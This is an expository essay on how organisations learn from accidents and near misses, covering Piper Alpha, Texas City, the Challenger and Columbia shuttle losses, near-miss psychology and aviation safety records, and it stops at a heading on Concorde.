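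At about 21:45 the other pump stopped. The night crew knew that the first pump was due for maintenance, but not that its valve was missing, because the two jobs had separate permits. They started the first pump, and condensate escaped around the plate and exploded at about 22:00.

The platform was originally designed to handle oil, with walls that could resist fire but not explosions. The blast broke through them and started an oil fire. The fire pumps did not start automatically because managers kept them on manual control while divers were working, so that the intakes could not suck the divers in. The neighbouring platforms went on pumping oil. About 20 minutes after the first explosion, the heat burst a large gas pipeline from one of them. Many of the crew waited in the living quarters for helicopters that could not land, and smoke killed most of those who stayed. Of the 226 people on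 board, 61 survived, many of them by climbing down or jumping into the sea.

Warnings preceded this disaster too. In 1987 a worker died on Piper Alpha after failures in the permit system and the handover between shifts. Consultants had also told the owner, Occidental, that a fire fed by the gas pipelines would be very hard to survive. But a government inspector who visited weeks before the disaster found little wrong.

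### From fixed rules to safety cases

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha and made 106 recommendations in 1990. The British government accepted them all. It moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It also required the operator of every installation to write a safety case, a documented argument made in advance that the installation is acceptably safe. Cullen took the idea partly from the British rules that implemented the Seveso directive on land.

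Under fixed rules, an operator could satisfy an inspector by having fire pumps of the right size. For a safety case, the operator has to show that people could survive a fire on that particular platform, so it has to consider what happens if the pumps are set to manual. It must also reduce risks until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The operator cannot run the installation unless HSE accepts the case.

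Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She wanted them to look for ways it could fail, and she found little solid evidence that safety cases had reduced accidents. Britain's Nimrod military aircraft illustrates her objection. One exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, after the manufacturer had completed a safety case. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. They had left many hazards unresolved and relied mostly on the aircraft's good record to argue that it was safe.

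The sociologist Andrew Hopkins defended the approach in *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012), arguing that the document is only one part of a system that also needs a general legal duty to reduce risk, workforce involvement and a regulator with enough expertise to challenge the operator. By that standard, the Nimrod review shows what happens when nobody competent challenges the safety case.

A safety case can cover failures that have not happened yet if the people writing it have a method for imagining them. One such method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which ICI developed in the 1960s. A team goes through the plant pipe by pipe and asks what would follow if there were no flow, too much flow, reverse flow or the wrong substance in the pipe. At Bhopal, asking about the wrong substance would have led a team to consider water in the tank. But the team still decides which answers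 are credible, and people usually judge that by the accidents they know about. Hopkins's condition therefore seems the important one, because a regulator who only checks that the document is complete will mostly get a record of past lessons.

### Why Texas City's injury rate was misleading

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tall distillation tower. As at Three Mile Island, a level reading misled the operators. The gauge covered only the bottom of the tower, and it showed the level falling while the liquid was rising to more than 150 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid overflowed into an old vent stack that opened straight into the air. The resulting vapour cloud exploded, killing 15 people in and around temporary office trailers and injuring 180.

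The refinery recorded its lowest injury rate ever in 2004, even though three workers died there that year. The CSB found that managers had treated this rate as a sign that the refinery was safe. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reached the same conclusion about BP's American refineries.

Injury rates mostly count falls, cuts and strains, which depend on things like handrails and gloves. Large explosions result from problems like corroded pipes, faulty alarms and overfilled vessels, so a company can reduce injuries while neglecting the risk of an explosion. Major explosions are also so rare that most years' injury figures don't reflect the risk. Suppose a refinery has 15 injuries a year, and poor maintenance raises the chance of a major explosion from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 100. The danger is ten times greater, but in about 99 years out of 100 there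 will be no explosion to affect the injury figures.

Better evidence was available, since the CSB found eight earlier releases of flammable vapour from the same kind of stack at the site between 1994 and 2004. It also found that in the ten years before the explosion OSHA had made only nine planned, comprehensive inspections nationwide under its 1992 standard, none of them at a refinery. In 2010, on the CSB's recommendation, the oil industry began publishing counts of leaks and other process failures separately from injuries. Such failures happen often enough to show a trend, but experiments on near misses suggest that managers may still find them reassuring.

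### How organisations forget

Kletz thought that even lessons people had learned properly would not last. In *Lessons from Disaster* (1993) he argued that organisations have no memory of their own, and that after ten years or so most of the people who remember an accident have moved on. The procedure it led to survives for a while after the reason for it has been forgotten. Then someone trying to save time or money drops it as a nuisance. Kletz's remedy was to include the reason and the story of the accident in the written instruction.

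Whole industries can forget in the same way. In January 1983 a petrol tank in Newark, New Jersey, overflowed while workers were filling it, and the vapour exploded, killing one person. In December 2005 a tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London, overflowed after its gauge stuck and its backup switch failed. The explosion injured 43 people, and probably would have killed many if it had not happened early on a Sunday. The depot was covered by the British version of the Seveso rules, but the operators' safety assessments had treated a burning pool of fuel as the worst realistic accident, even though vapour from an overflowing tank had already exploded in Newark. In October 2009 there was another such explosion, at a depot in Puerto Rico with an unreliable gauge.

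### Have accidents become less frequent?

The best American evidence comes from the accidents that companies must report under the EPA's risk management programme. The EPA counted 1,517 from 2004 to 2013, about 152 a year, and 488 from 2016 to 2020, about 98 a year. The number of sites in the programme fell only slightly, so the rate per site dropped by roughly a third. That is encouraging, but companies report these accidents themselves, and because every site had to follow the rules, there is no comparison group to show what caused the fall. In Europe, major accidents reported under the Seveso directive have stayed at around 30 a year.

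HSE's count of the more serious offshore oil and gas leaks fell from about 140 in 1999–2000 to 61 in 2008–09, then rose to 85 the next year. Britain has not had another disaster like Piper Alpha, but even if such disasters happened once every 20 years on average, there would be about a 15 percent chance of having none in the 38 years since. The leak counts are therefore better evidence of progress than the absence of another catastrophe.

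### The Chemical Safety Board in 2026

The CSB depends on persuasion. Companies, trade associations and states have adopted many of its more than 1,000 recommendations, according to Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. But a company can ignore the Board. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026) reported in October that Yenkin-Majestic, whose resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, had a fatal explosion in 2021, had not answered the Board's letters. The Board sent one of them after the company pleaded guilty to a federal crime over the explosion.

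The Trump administration wants to abolish the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), and the CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* asks for $0. The White House says that the CSB duplicates the work of OSHA and the EPA, and that its independence from the president is unconstitutional. Sherwood (2026), in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*, describes this as the president's sixth attempt. The White House released the request in April, and on 26 May a 900,000-gallon chemical tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. The CSB sent a team to investigate. The duplication argument is weak, because OSHA and the EPA mainly ask whether a company broke their rules, and an agency is badly placed to find fault with its own rules.

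Congress has so far kept the Board open, providing $14 million for fiscal 2026 (American Society of Safety Professionals, *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding*, 2026). For 2027, a House subcommittee first proposed a cut of more than 41 percent (Safety+Health, *‘What does improve safety is people,’ Chemical Safety Board member says*). By July the House draft was back at $14 million, according to the Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, whose district includes Longview. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill on 12 November, but Congress had not settled the full-year budget by the start of December.

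In 2024 the EPA issued a rule that strengthened its risk management programme, partly by making some plants consider inherently safer designs. It is now amending that rule to remove what the government's regulatory agenda, published by OMB, calls duplicative requirements and unnecessary burdens. The CSB has called the rollback "a significant step backwards".

Even with its budget intact, the Board could run out of members. Only two of its five seats are filled. Both members' terms end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*.

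## The space shuttle and the misreading of near misses

NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and all seven people aboard died each time. In both cases the fault that destroyed the shuttle had already caused damage on earlier flights that landed safely. NASA's engineers had measured that damage and discussed it at formal reviews. Information had spread much more widely than it did before Three Mile Island, but people took each safe landing as a sign that the fault was tolerable.

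### The seals in Challenger's boosters

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the ground. Workers joined the sections of their casings at the launch site, and two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around each of these "field joints". Putty kept the hot gas away from the rings. When the booster ignited, the pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap between the steel walls and seal the gap within a fraction of a second. The second ring was a backup.

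In a 1977 pressure test, engineers discovered that the steel walls bent apart at the joint instead of together, widening the gap just when the rings had to close it. According to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, called the design unacceptable, and in 1978 they warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". The contractor, Morton Thiokol, thought the problem was minor, and the design stayed. In late 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened, so the failure of a single ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, but headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

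The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch, and ships had recovered the boosters from 23 of those flights. After 14 of those 23 flights, engineers found that hot gas had reached the O-rings in the field joints or the nozzle joint.

| Flight | Joint temperature | Field joints | Nozzle joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | Erosion | None |
| STS-6, April 1983 | 67°F | None | Heating |
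| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion | Erosion |
| 41-C, April 1984 | 63°F | Heating | Erosion |
| 41-D, August 1984 | 70°F | Erosion | Erosion, gas leak |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Erosion, gas leak | Gas leak |
| 51-D, April 1985 | 67°F | None | Erosion |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | None | Erosion, gas leak |
| 51-G, June 1985 | 70°F | None | Erosion, gas leak |
| 51-F, July 1985 | 81°F | None | Heating |
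| 51-I, August 1985 | 76°F | None | Erosion |
| 61-A, October 1985 | 75°F | Gas leak | Erosion |
| 61-B, November 1985 | 76°F | None | Erosion, gas leak |
| 61-C, January 1986 | 58°F | Erosion | Erosion, gas leak |

A gas leak here means gas got past the first ring before it sealed. Erosion means gas burned away part of a ring.

In 1984 Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring that had sealed, and found in a laboratory test that a ring still held with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted the difference as a safety margin. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission, objected because the rings were not designed to burn at all. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

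Flight 51-B should have ended confidence in the calculation. One of its nozzle rings had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had never sealed. The second ring also eroded but held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which barred flights until the problem was solved or explained. He then waived it for every later flight. NASA concluded that the ring had been defective from the start and that a leak test at higher pressure would catch any similar defect.

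That test was damaging the seals. Technicians checked the two rings by pumping air between them, and the air blew holes in the putty that later let hot gas through. Nozzle rings had shown damage on 12 percent of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56 percent at 100 pounds and 88 percent at 200. Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers knew about the effect. Nichols and Wildavsky described this kind of harm in nuclear plants, but NASA had some reason to accept it, since the stronger test was better at finding a ring that would not seal.

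### The flights left out of the temperature data

Flight 51-C, the coldest so far, had left jet-black soot between the rings of a field joint. Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

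On 27 January 1986, the night before Challenger's launch, forecasters predicted freezing weather, and Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, recounts that company executives and Marshall's project managers rejected a delay. They had looked at temperatures only for the flights with damaged field joints. Those temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, and gas had leaked past an O-ring at both ends of the range.

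The flights without damage would have shown the pattern, because all of them had been warm. According to the Presidential Commission, field joints had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The second figure should be three of 19, because the 20 include the flight whose boosters sank. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 250. The stronger leak test might explain part of this, since all four cold flights came after NASA introduced it. But among the 15 flights with field joints tested at the higher pressure, those joints were damaged on all four cold flights and two of the 11 warm ones.

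The next morning the joint was at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. It leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the recent trouble with the seals or the engineers' objections. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

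### Columbia and the falling foam

After the joint failure that killed Challenger's crew, NASA stopped flying for 32 months and redesigned the booster joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters. No booster joint failed in the remaining 110 flights. Meanwhile, however, NASA was getting used to another fault.

Foam insulated the shuttle's external fuel tank and kept ice from forming on it. The original specifications allowed no debris to hit the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, because its heat protection was fragile. But debris struck it on the first flight, in 1981, and engineers had to replace about 300 of its heat-resistant tiles. Later flights returned with about 140 dents on average. Technicians repaired them before the next launch, and NASA came to treat foam as a maintenance matter that affected the schedule more than the crew's safety. The Columbia Accident Investigation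 Board (CAIB) found that people throughout the organisation tolerated the foam problem without enough engineering justification.

Two of the earlier flights deserved more attention than they got. In December 1988 debris from a booster damaged more than 700 of Atlantis's tiles and tore one off, in a spot that happened to have a thick metal plate underneath. In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off Atlantis's tank and hit a booster. NASA investigated the strike only minimally, as strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* points out, and the deadline for the study slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

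On 16 January 2003 a piece of foam from the same part of the tank, weighing less than two pounds, hit the front edge of Columbia's left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing through a hole in its heat protection, and Columbia broke up over Texas. Investigators later fired foam at a similar wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across. NASA had learned little about this danger from years of dented tiles, because the front edge was made of a different material and most of the dents came from much smaller pieces.

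### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied Challenger for years and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. The Presidential Commission had criticised managers who knew of the danger and failed to act or to tell their superiors. Vaughan thought most of them had followed NASA's rules and sincerely believed that the joint was safe enough. In her view, the real failure was normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known fault as normal because it has not yet caused an accident.

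This acceptance was gradual. Engineers found unexpected damage, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. When more damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, not with the original design, which allowed none. Each decision was a small change from the one before and had some data behind it, so nobody had to decide whether to fly with rings that regularly burned.

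Vaughan thought that poor communication between the layers of NASA made this worse. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA volume, gives her term for it, "structural secrecy". Information lost detail as it went up the hierarchy. After flight 51-C, Thiokol gave Marshall a detailed analysis that mentioned the cold. The top-level review two weeks later included only a single reference to the damage, which called it acceptable and did not mention temperature.

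The Columbia board concluded that the organisational causes of Challenger had recurred, and it gave them as much weight as the physical cause, according to its summary on Spaceflight Now. This conclusion fits Vaughan's theory, but she largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, so the board's explanation of why damage was accepted is not an independent test of that theory. The board's evidence about foam does not depend on her, and it shows an acceptance of damage similar to that before Challenger.

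A serious objection to Vaughan is that the people who understood the seals best never came to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if a field joint failed in the same way as the nozzle joint on 51-B. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report about the struggling repair team with the word "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked NASA to list the problem as closed while engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Presidential Commission asked Brian Russell why he had drafted the request, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." The sociologist Charles Perrow accordingly argued that Vaughan's explanation substituted culture for power. On this view, managers under pressure to launch overruled engineers who knew better.

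Vaughan can reply that many of these engineers had accepted the damage earlier. Boisjoly wrote in his memo that the "mistakenly accepted position" had been to fly without fear of failure while looking for a remedy. Vaughan's theory therefore explains the years up to early 1985 better than the last six months before the accident, when the dissent was explicit and in writing. The two explanations also call for different reforms. Outsiders who compare the damage with the original design could interrupt a gradual drift, but they would have done little for Boisjoly, who needed the authority to stop a launch.

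### How people judge a lucky escape

Experiments suggest that people would misread near misses even without pressure from a launch schedule. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a space mission manager whose decisions led to success, failure or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. Both the students and the NASA participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated the manager whose mission failed differently from both.

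In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew of near misses chose riskier options. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described one of these experiments in a 2011 Harvard Business Review article. Participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover when a dust storm was likely and would have a 40 percent chance of wrecking its wheels. About three-quarters of those who had heard that the rover had come through earlier storms drove on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

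Driving on could be sensible if the earlier near misses were evidence that the wheels were tougher than expected. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The decision to drive on therefore seems to reflect a change of mood more than learning.

The result extends beyond spacecraft. Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, reports a study in which 142 pilots read about other pilots who took off in doubtful weather. They judged a pilot who flew into cloud but managed to turn back similarly to one who had no trouble. Most participants flew small aircraft and had limited experience, so airline crews might respond differently.

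In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people underestimated the danger when they thought of a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but were more willing to take precautions when they thought of it as a disaster that almost happened. All these participants were reacting to invented cases with little at stake, but the results fit what managers did after Atlantis lost foam in 2002.

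### Do organisations learn more from failure?

Madsen and Vinit Desai examined more than 4,600 orbital launch attempts between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. In *Failing to Learn* (2010), they conclude that organisations learned more from their failures than from their successes and retained those lessons longer. By their estimate, organisations kept 89 percent of what they learned from a failure after one year, but only 34 percent of what they learned from a success. If those rates stayed constant, after three years organisations would keep about 70 percent of what they learned from a failure and about 4 percent of what they learned from a success. According to strategy+business, they also found that organisations learned little from near misses and small failures.

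Apparent evidence of learning from failure can be a statistical artefact. Studies of this kind usually count an organisation's past successes and failures and test whether each count predicts the next result. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, applied this method to random data in which every attempt had a 1 percent chance of failing and nobody learned anything. It still tended to produce strong evidence of learning from failure. Between one failure and the next, the count of successes keeps rising, and the run always ends in a failure. More successes therefore seem to make failure more likely, and an apparent protective effect of past failures offsets this in the model.

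Bennett and Snyder used a method without this flaw to study about 112,000 American liver transplants, and found no sign that a patient's death made the hospital's next operation safer. They list Madsen and Desai's study among those with a design similar to the flawed one, but note that other adjustments in these studies may have reduced the problem. The finding about rockets could still be right, but its exact percentages deserve little weight.

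Kletz's warning that organisations forget their lessons applies to rocket makers too. After an electrical fault destroyed a Delta rocket in 1986, the launch industry inspected its rockets' wiring and developed new tools and procedures, according to The Space Review. Twelve years later, another rocket failed because of the same type of fault.

Satellite launches are also a favourable case for learning from failure. About 9 percent of the attempts in Madsen and Desai's data failed, the failures were obvious within minutes or hours, and most of the rockets carried no people. A society that cannot accept that failure rate has to learn mainly from near misses, which organisations seem to handle much worse.

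### What a near miss is evidence of

An organisation may have had only one serious accident, or none, and what happened is only one of the things that could have happened. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, a 1991 paper by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, describes two ways to learn more from so little history. People can study a single event in more detail, looking at the decisions and expectations along the way as well as the result, and collecting different interpretations of what happened. They can also work through events that nearly happened or might have happened, as armies do in war games.

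The paper calls learning reliable when members of an organisation come to share an understanding of events, and valid when the understanding helps them predict and control what happens. NASA's view of the O-rings was widely shared among managers, but it was wrong. Asking for more interpretations makes agreement harder, which is uncomfortable for an organisation with a launch date to meet, but it may be the only way to discover such a mistake.

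March, Sproull and Tamuz also saw that near misses are ambiguous. When a pilot avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that collisions are a danger and that pilots can avoid them. After flight 51-B, somebody at NASA could reasonably have said that the backup ring had worked, and somebody else that one ring had failed completely and the other had started to burn.

A run of flights without a disaster is surprisingly weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose engineers thought it equally likely that flying with damaged seals carried a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 25 chance of disaster. After 14 damaged flights without a disaster, they should raise their confidence in the lower figure only from 50 percent to about 64 percent, leaving about a 36 percent chance that the risk on the next such flight was 1 in 25.

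Finding out what stopped the accident is more informative. If a safeguard worked as designed, with a measured margin to spare, the event is some evidence of safety. But Atlantis was protected by a metal plate that happened to lie under its missing tile, and the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 was harmless because the reactor happened to be at low power. Once investigators know what stopped the accident, they can ask whether it would have worked under slightly different conditions. NASA already had reason to doubt the seals, because the backup ring that held in 51-B's nozzle joint was less dependable in a field joint, and Thiokol had measured how slowly rubber responded in the cold.

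It also matters whether anyone had predicted the damage. Engineers who understand a fault should be able to predict how bad it will get. Here the erosion reached 0.171 inches against a predicted maximum of 0.090, which showed that they did not understand it. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Presidential Commission, suggested to Mulloy that the failed prediction for the nozzle joint should have cast doubt on the similar analysis of the field joint. Finally, a comparison has to include the uneventful flights, which should have been in the temperature data.

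Collecting such information depends on somebody recognising the event as a near miss. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of problems on NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. The study found that NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project.

In July 2005, on the first flight after Columbia, Discovery's tank shed a piece of foam weighing about a pound. It missed the orbiter, and the crew landed safely. This time NASA grounded the fleet while Discovery was still in orbit, and no shuttle flew again for almost a year.

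## Airliners, reactors and the amount of experience safety claims need

The space shuttle flew 135 times in thirty years, which is about as many flights as airlines make in two minutes. Fatal airline crashes are so rare that commercial aviation is the best evidence that an industry can become safe by learning from its accidents. Supporters of nuclear power sometimes cite this record as a reason to trust reactors, but the sociologist John Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that airliners are safe because of an amount of experience that reactors do not have.

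### The fall in fatal accidents

Eight of the 38.7 million flights in 2025 had fatal accidents, which killed 394 people on board, according to the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026). A single crash of a full airliner can double a year's death toll, so averages over several years are more informative. The rate fell by more than a third, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25.

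The improvement over half a century is far larger. MIT News reports that the risk of death per passenger boarding, as measured by Arnold Barnett of MIT, fell by a factor of almost 40.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

Manufacturers' own accident counts need care because they can omit recent crashes. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports a 60 percent fall in the fatal accident rate between the last two decades. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives a rate of 0.09 per million flights for 2025. Both leave out the crash of Air India flight 171 in June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified its cause. Including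 it would raise the Airbus figure to about 0.11.

Airbus gives much of the credit to technology. It sorts jets into four generations, from those with the dials and gauges of the 1950s to the computer-controlled aircraft that began with its A320 in 1988. The ten-year average fatal accident rates for the four generations are 2.45, 1.11, 0.14 and 0.04 per million flights. The first two rates date from the early 1980s and the late 2000s, when those jets were going out of use, so the gaps between them and the later rates partly reflect the era as well as the design. The last two rates cover the same ten years, but the third generation includes many ageing freighters.

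The figures for particular kinds of accident are more persuasive. Third-generation jets had better navigation displays and a system that warns pilots of high ground, and their crews flew them into the ground while still in control 87 percent less often than crews of second-generation jets. Fourth-generation jets have computers that stop pilots from exceeding the aircraft's limits, and their rate of loss-of-control accidents was 91 percent lower than the third generation's. Engineers designed this equipment to prevent these kinds of accident, and knew to do so because so many aircraft had already crashed in these ways.

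### The Comet and the investigation of crashes

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. One broke up in a storm near Calcutta in May 1953, and investigators blamed the weather. On 10 January 1954 another broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The British airline BOAC stopped flying its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes to address every cause they could think of. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a third Comet fell into the sea near Naples with 21 people aboard.

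Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered its cabin pressure to imitate repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including its real ones, the cabin split at the corner of a window. The cause was metal fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads. Wreckage recovered off Elba showed that the Comet lost there had started to break at the corner of an antenna opening in the roof.

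De Havilland had put a section of cabin through about 18,000 cycles of pressure without trouble, while the Elba aircraft had made fewer than 1,300 flights. But the company had first subjected its test section to much higher pressure, to check its strength, and this had made the metal around the corners more resistant to fatigue. Downer uses the Comet to show how a careful test can mislead when it differs from real service in a way nobody thinks important. (He dates the two losses to 1953 and 1954, but both of those that the inquiry attributed to fatigue were in 1954.)

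The Comet also shows the danger of correcting an error before finding its cause. None of the changes made after Elba dealt with the fatigue, and 21 more people died. Later airliners had stronger cabins and better-shaped openings, and manufacturers began testing whole fuselages for fatigue. De Havilland gained little from this, since Boeing had taken over much of the market by the time an improved Comet entered service in 1958.

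Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, now sets out how to investigate a crash. The country where the aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built and registered it can take part. The purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. Recorders built to survive a crash preserve the pilots' voices and hundreds of measurements. Investigators can only recommend changes. A regulator can then order every operator of that type of aircraft to make them, but nobody had that power over the Soviet ministries that ran the reactors of Chernobyl's design.

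Many countries do not follow these rules. IATA found that governments had completed only 63 percent of reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 as the convention requires. Mark Searle, an IATA official, said that only about half of investigations lead to a published final report (Orban, 2026, *IATA warns only half of air accident probes yield public final reports*). Africa had both the lowest completion rate, 19 percent, and the highest accident rate. But completing reports is evidently not enough to keep accident rates low, since the former Soviet countries of the Commonwealth of Independent States had the highest completion rate, 81 percent, and an accident rate in 2025 about twice the world average.

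### Confidential reports of near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Three years later, the warning from Davis-Besse similarly did not reach Three Mile Island.

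The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a scheme for reporting such events. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports as a neutral party. NASA removes anything that could identify the person reporting, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports and sends out alerts about the hazards they describe.

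Voluntary reports cannot show how often something happens, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent. Radar and flight recorders capture some of what people don't report, but somebody still has to look at the data. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American crashes, then searched the records for October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter near that airport had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route before the collision.

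Airlines and manufacturers can also grow used to a fault. In November 2025 an engine tore away from a UPS MD-11 freighter during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three crew and at least 11 people on the ground. Two months later the NTSB reported that Boeing had told operators in 2011 about four failures of an engine-mount part on three other aircraft, and had judged that such a failure would not endanger a flight. NASA had reasoned in much the same way about its O-rings. Aviation's safety record therefore can't be explained by saying the industry is immune to the mistakes others make.

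### Why tests cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Regulators expect an airliner's critical systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours of flight. Downer points out that no test can establish this. A single system would have to run without failing for more than 114,000 years, and testing a thousand copies side by side would still take 114 years.

Engineers therefore test the parts and calculate the reliability of the whole system by multiplying the failure probabilities of parts they assume to be independent. But failures can be linked. Birds fly in flocks, so an aircraft that hits a bird with one engine is more likely to hit one with the other. An engine can also explode and damage its neighbour. Nobody can test for every such link at these levels of reliability, for the same reason that nobody can test the whole system.

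Tests have to resemble reality, and engineers cannot be sure which differences between the two matter. To check that an engine can survive a bird strike, testers fire dead birds into it from a cannon while it runs at full power. They use freshly killed birds, because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still argue about the right species, number and speed. For most machines such doubts are harmless. But engineers who want a failure rate of one per 10,000 hours have to foresee conditions that arise about that often, and each tenfold improvement means foreseeing conditions ten times rarer, as Downer explains in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*.

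In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes how Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into panels ten inches square, with straps between them to stop a tear from spreading. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. But salt water had seeped between the layers of metal, the skin had developed fatigue cracks around its rivets, and a whole section gave way at once.

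Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one that results from a reasonable, well-supported engineering belief that turns out to be false. Such an accident differs from Challenger because better management could not have removed an error that nobody had reason to suspect. Aloha is a debatable example, since the NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance. The airline replied that it had followed the rules. Downer thinks the important failure was that the straps did not work as Boeing expected.

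By this reasoning, airliners should crash often. Downer explains the paradox by saying that the industry really depends on the record of earlier aircraft, not on its tests and calculations, despite what the paperwork implies. Regulators satisfy themselves that a new model differs only slightly from earlier ones and expect it to perform about as well, much as an insurer judges risk when setting a premium.

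This explains how regulators can predict an airliner's safety, but not how it became so safe. Downer attributes that to long service and repeated correction. Thousands of similar aircraft fly for decades and encounter rare combinations of circumstances that no test included. When one causes an accident, investigators find out what went wrong and engineers change the design. The lessons are often specific, such as how metal cracks around one arrangement of rivets in damp, salty air, and many would be useless for an aircraft built differently. Manufacturers therefore have to keep most of the design the same to keep benefiting from the lessons of past accidents.

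Airlines might save fuel with a radically different shape of aircraft, but manufacturers have forgone that possible saving for about seventy years to keep designs stable. They waited for decades of military experience before using computer-controlled flight and composite materials in airliners, even though both saved weight.

The large safety gains from new technology in the Airbus figures are a problem for this account. Downer can answer that each innovation went into an otherwise familiar aircraft after long use elsewhere. But he acknowledges research by Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi, who found that many aviation engineers regard the switch to composites as radical. If every successful innovation counts as small in hindsight, no evidence could contradict the theory. Testing it requires a case where people could agree beforehand that the design was new.

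### Concorde

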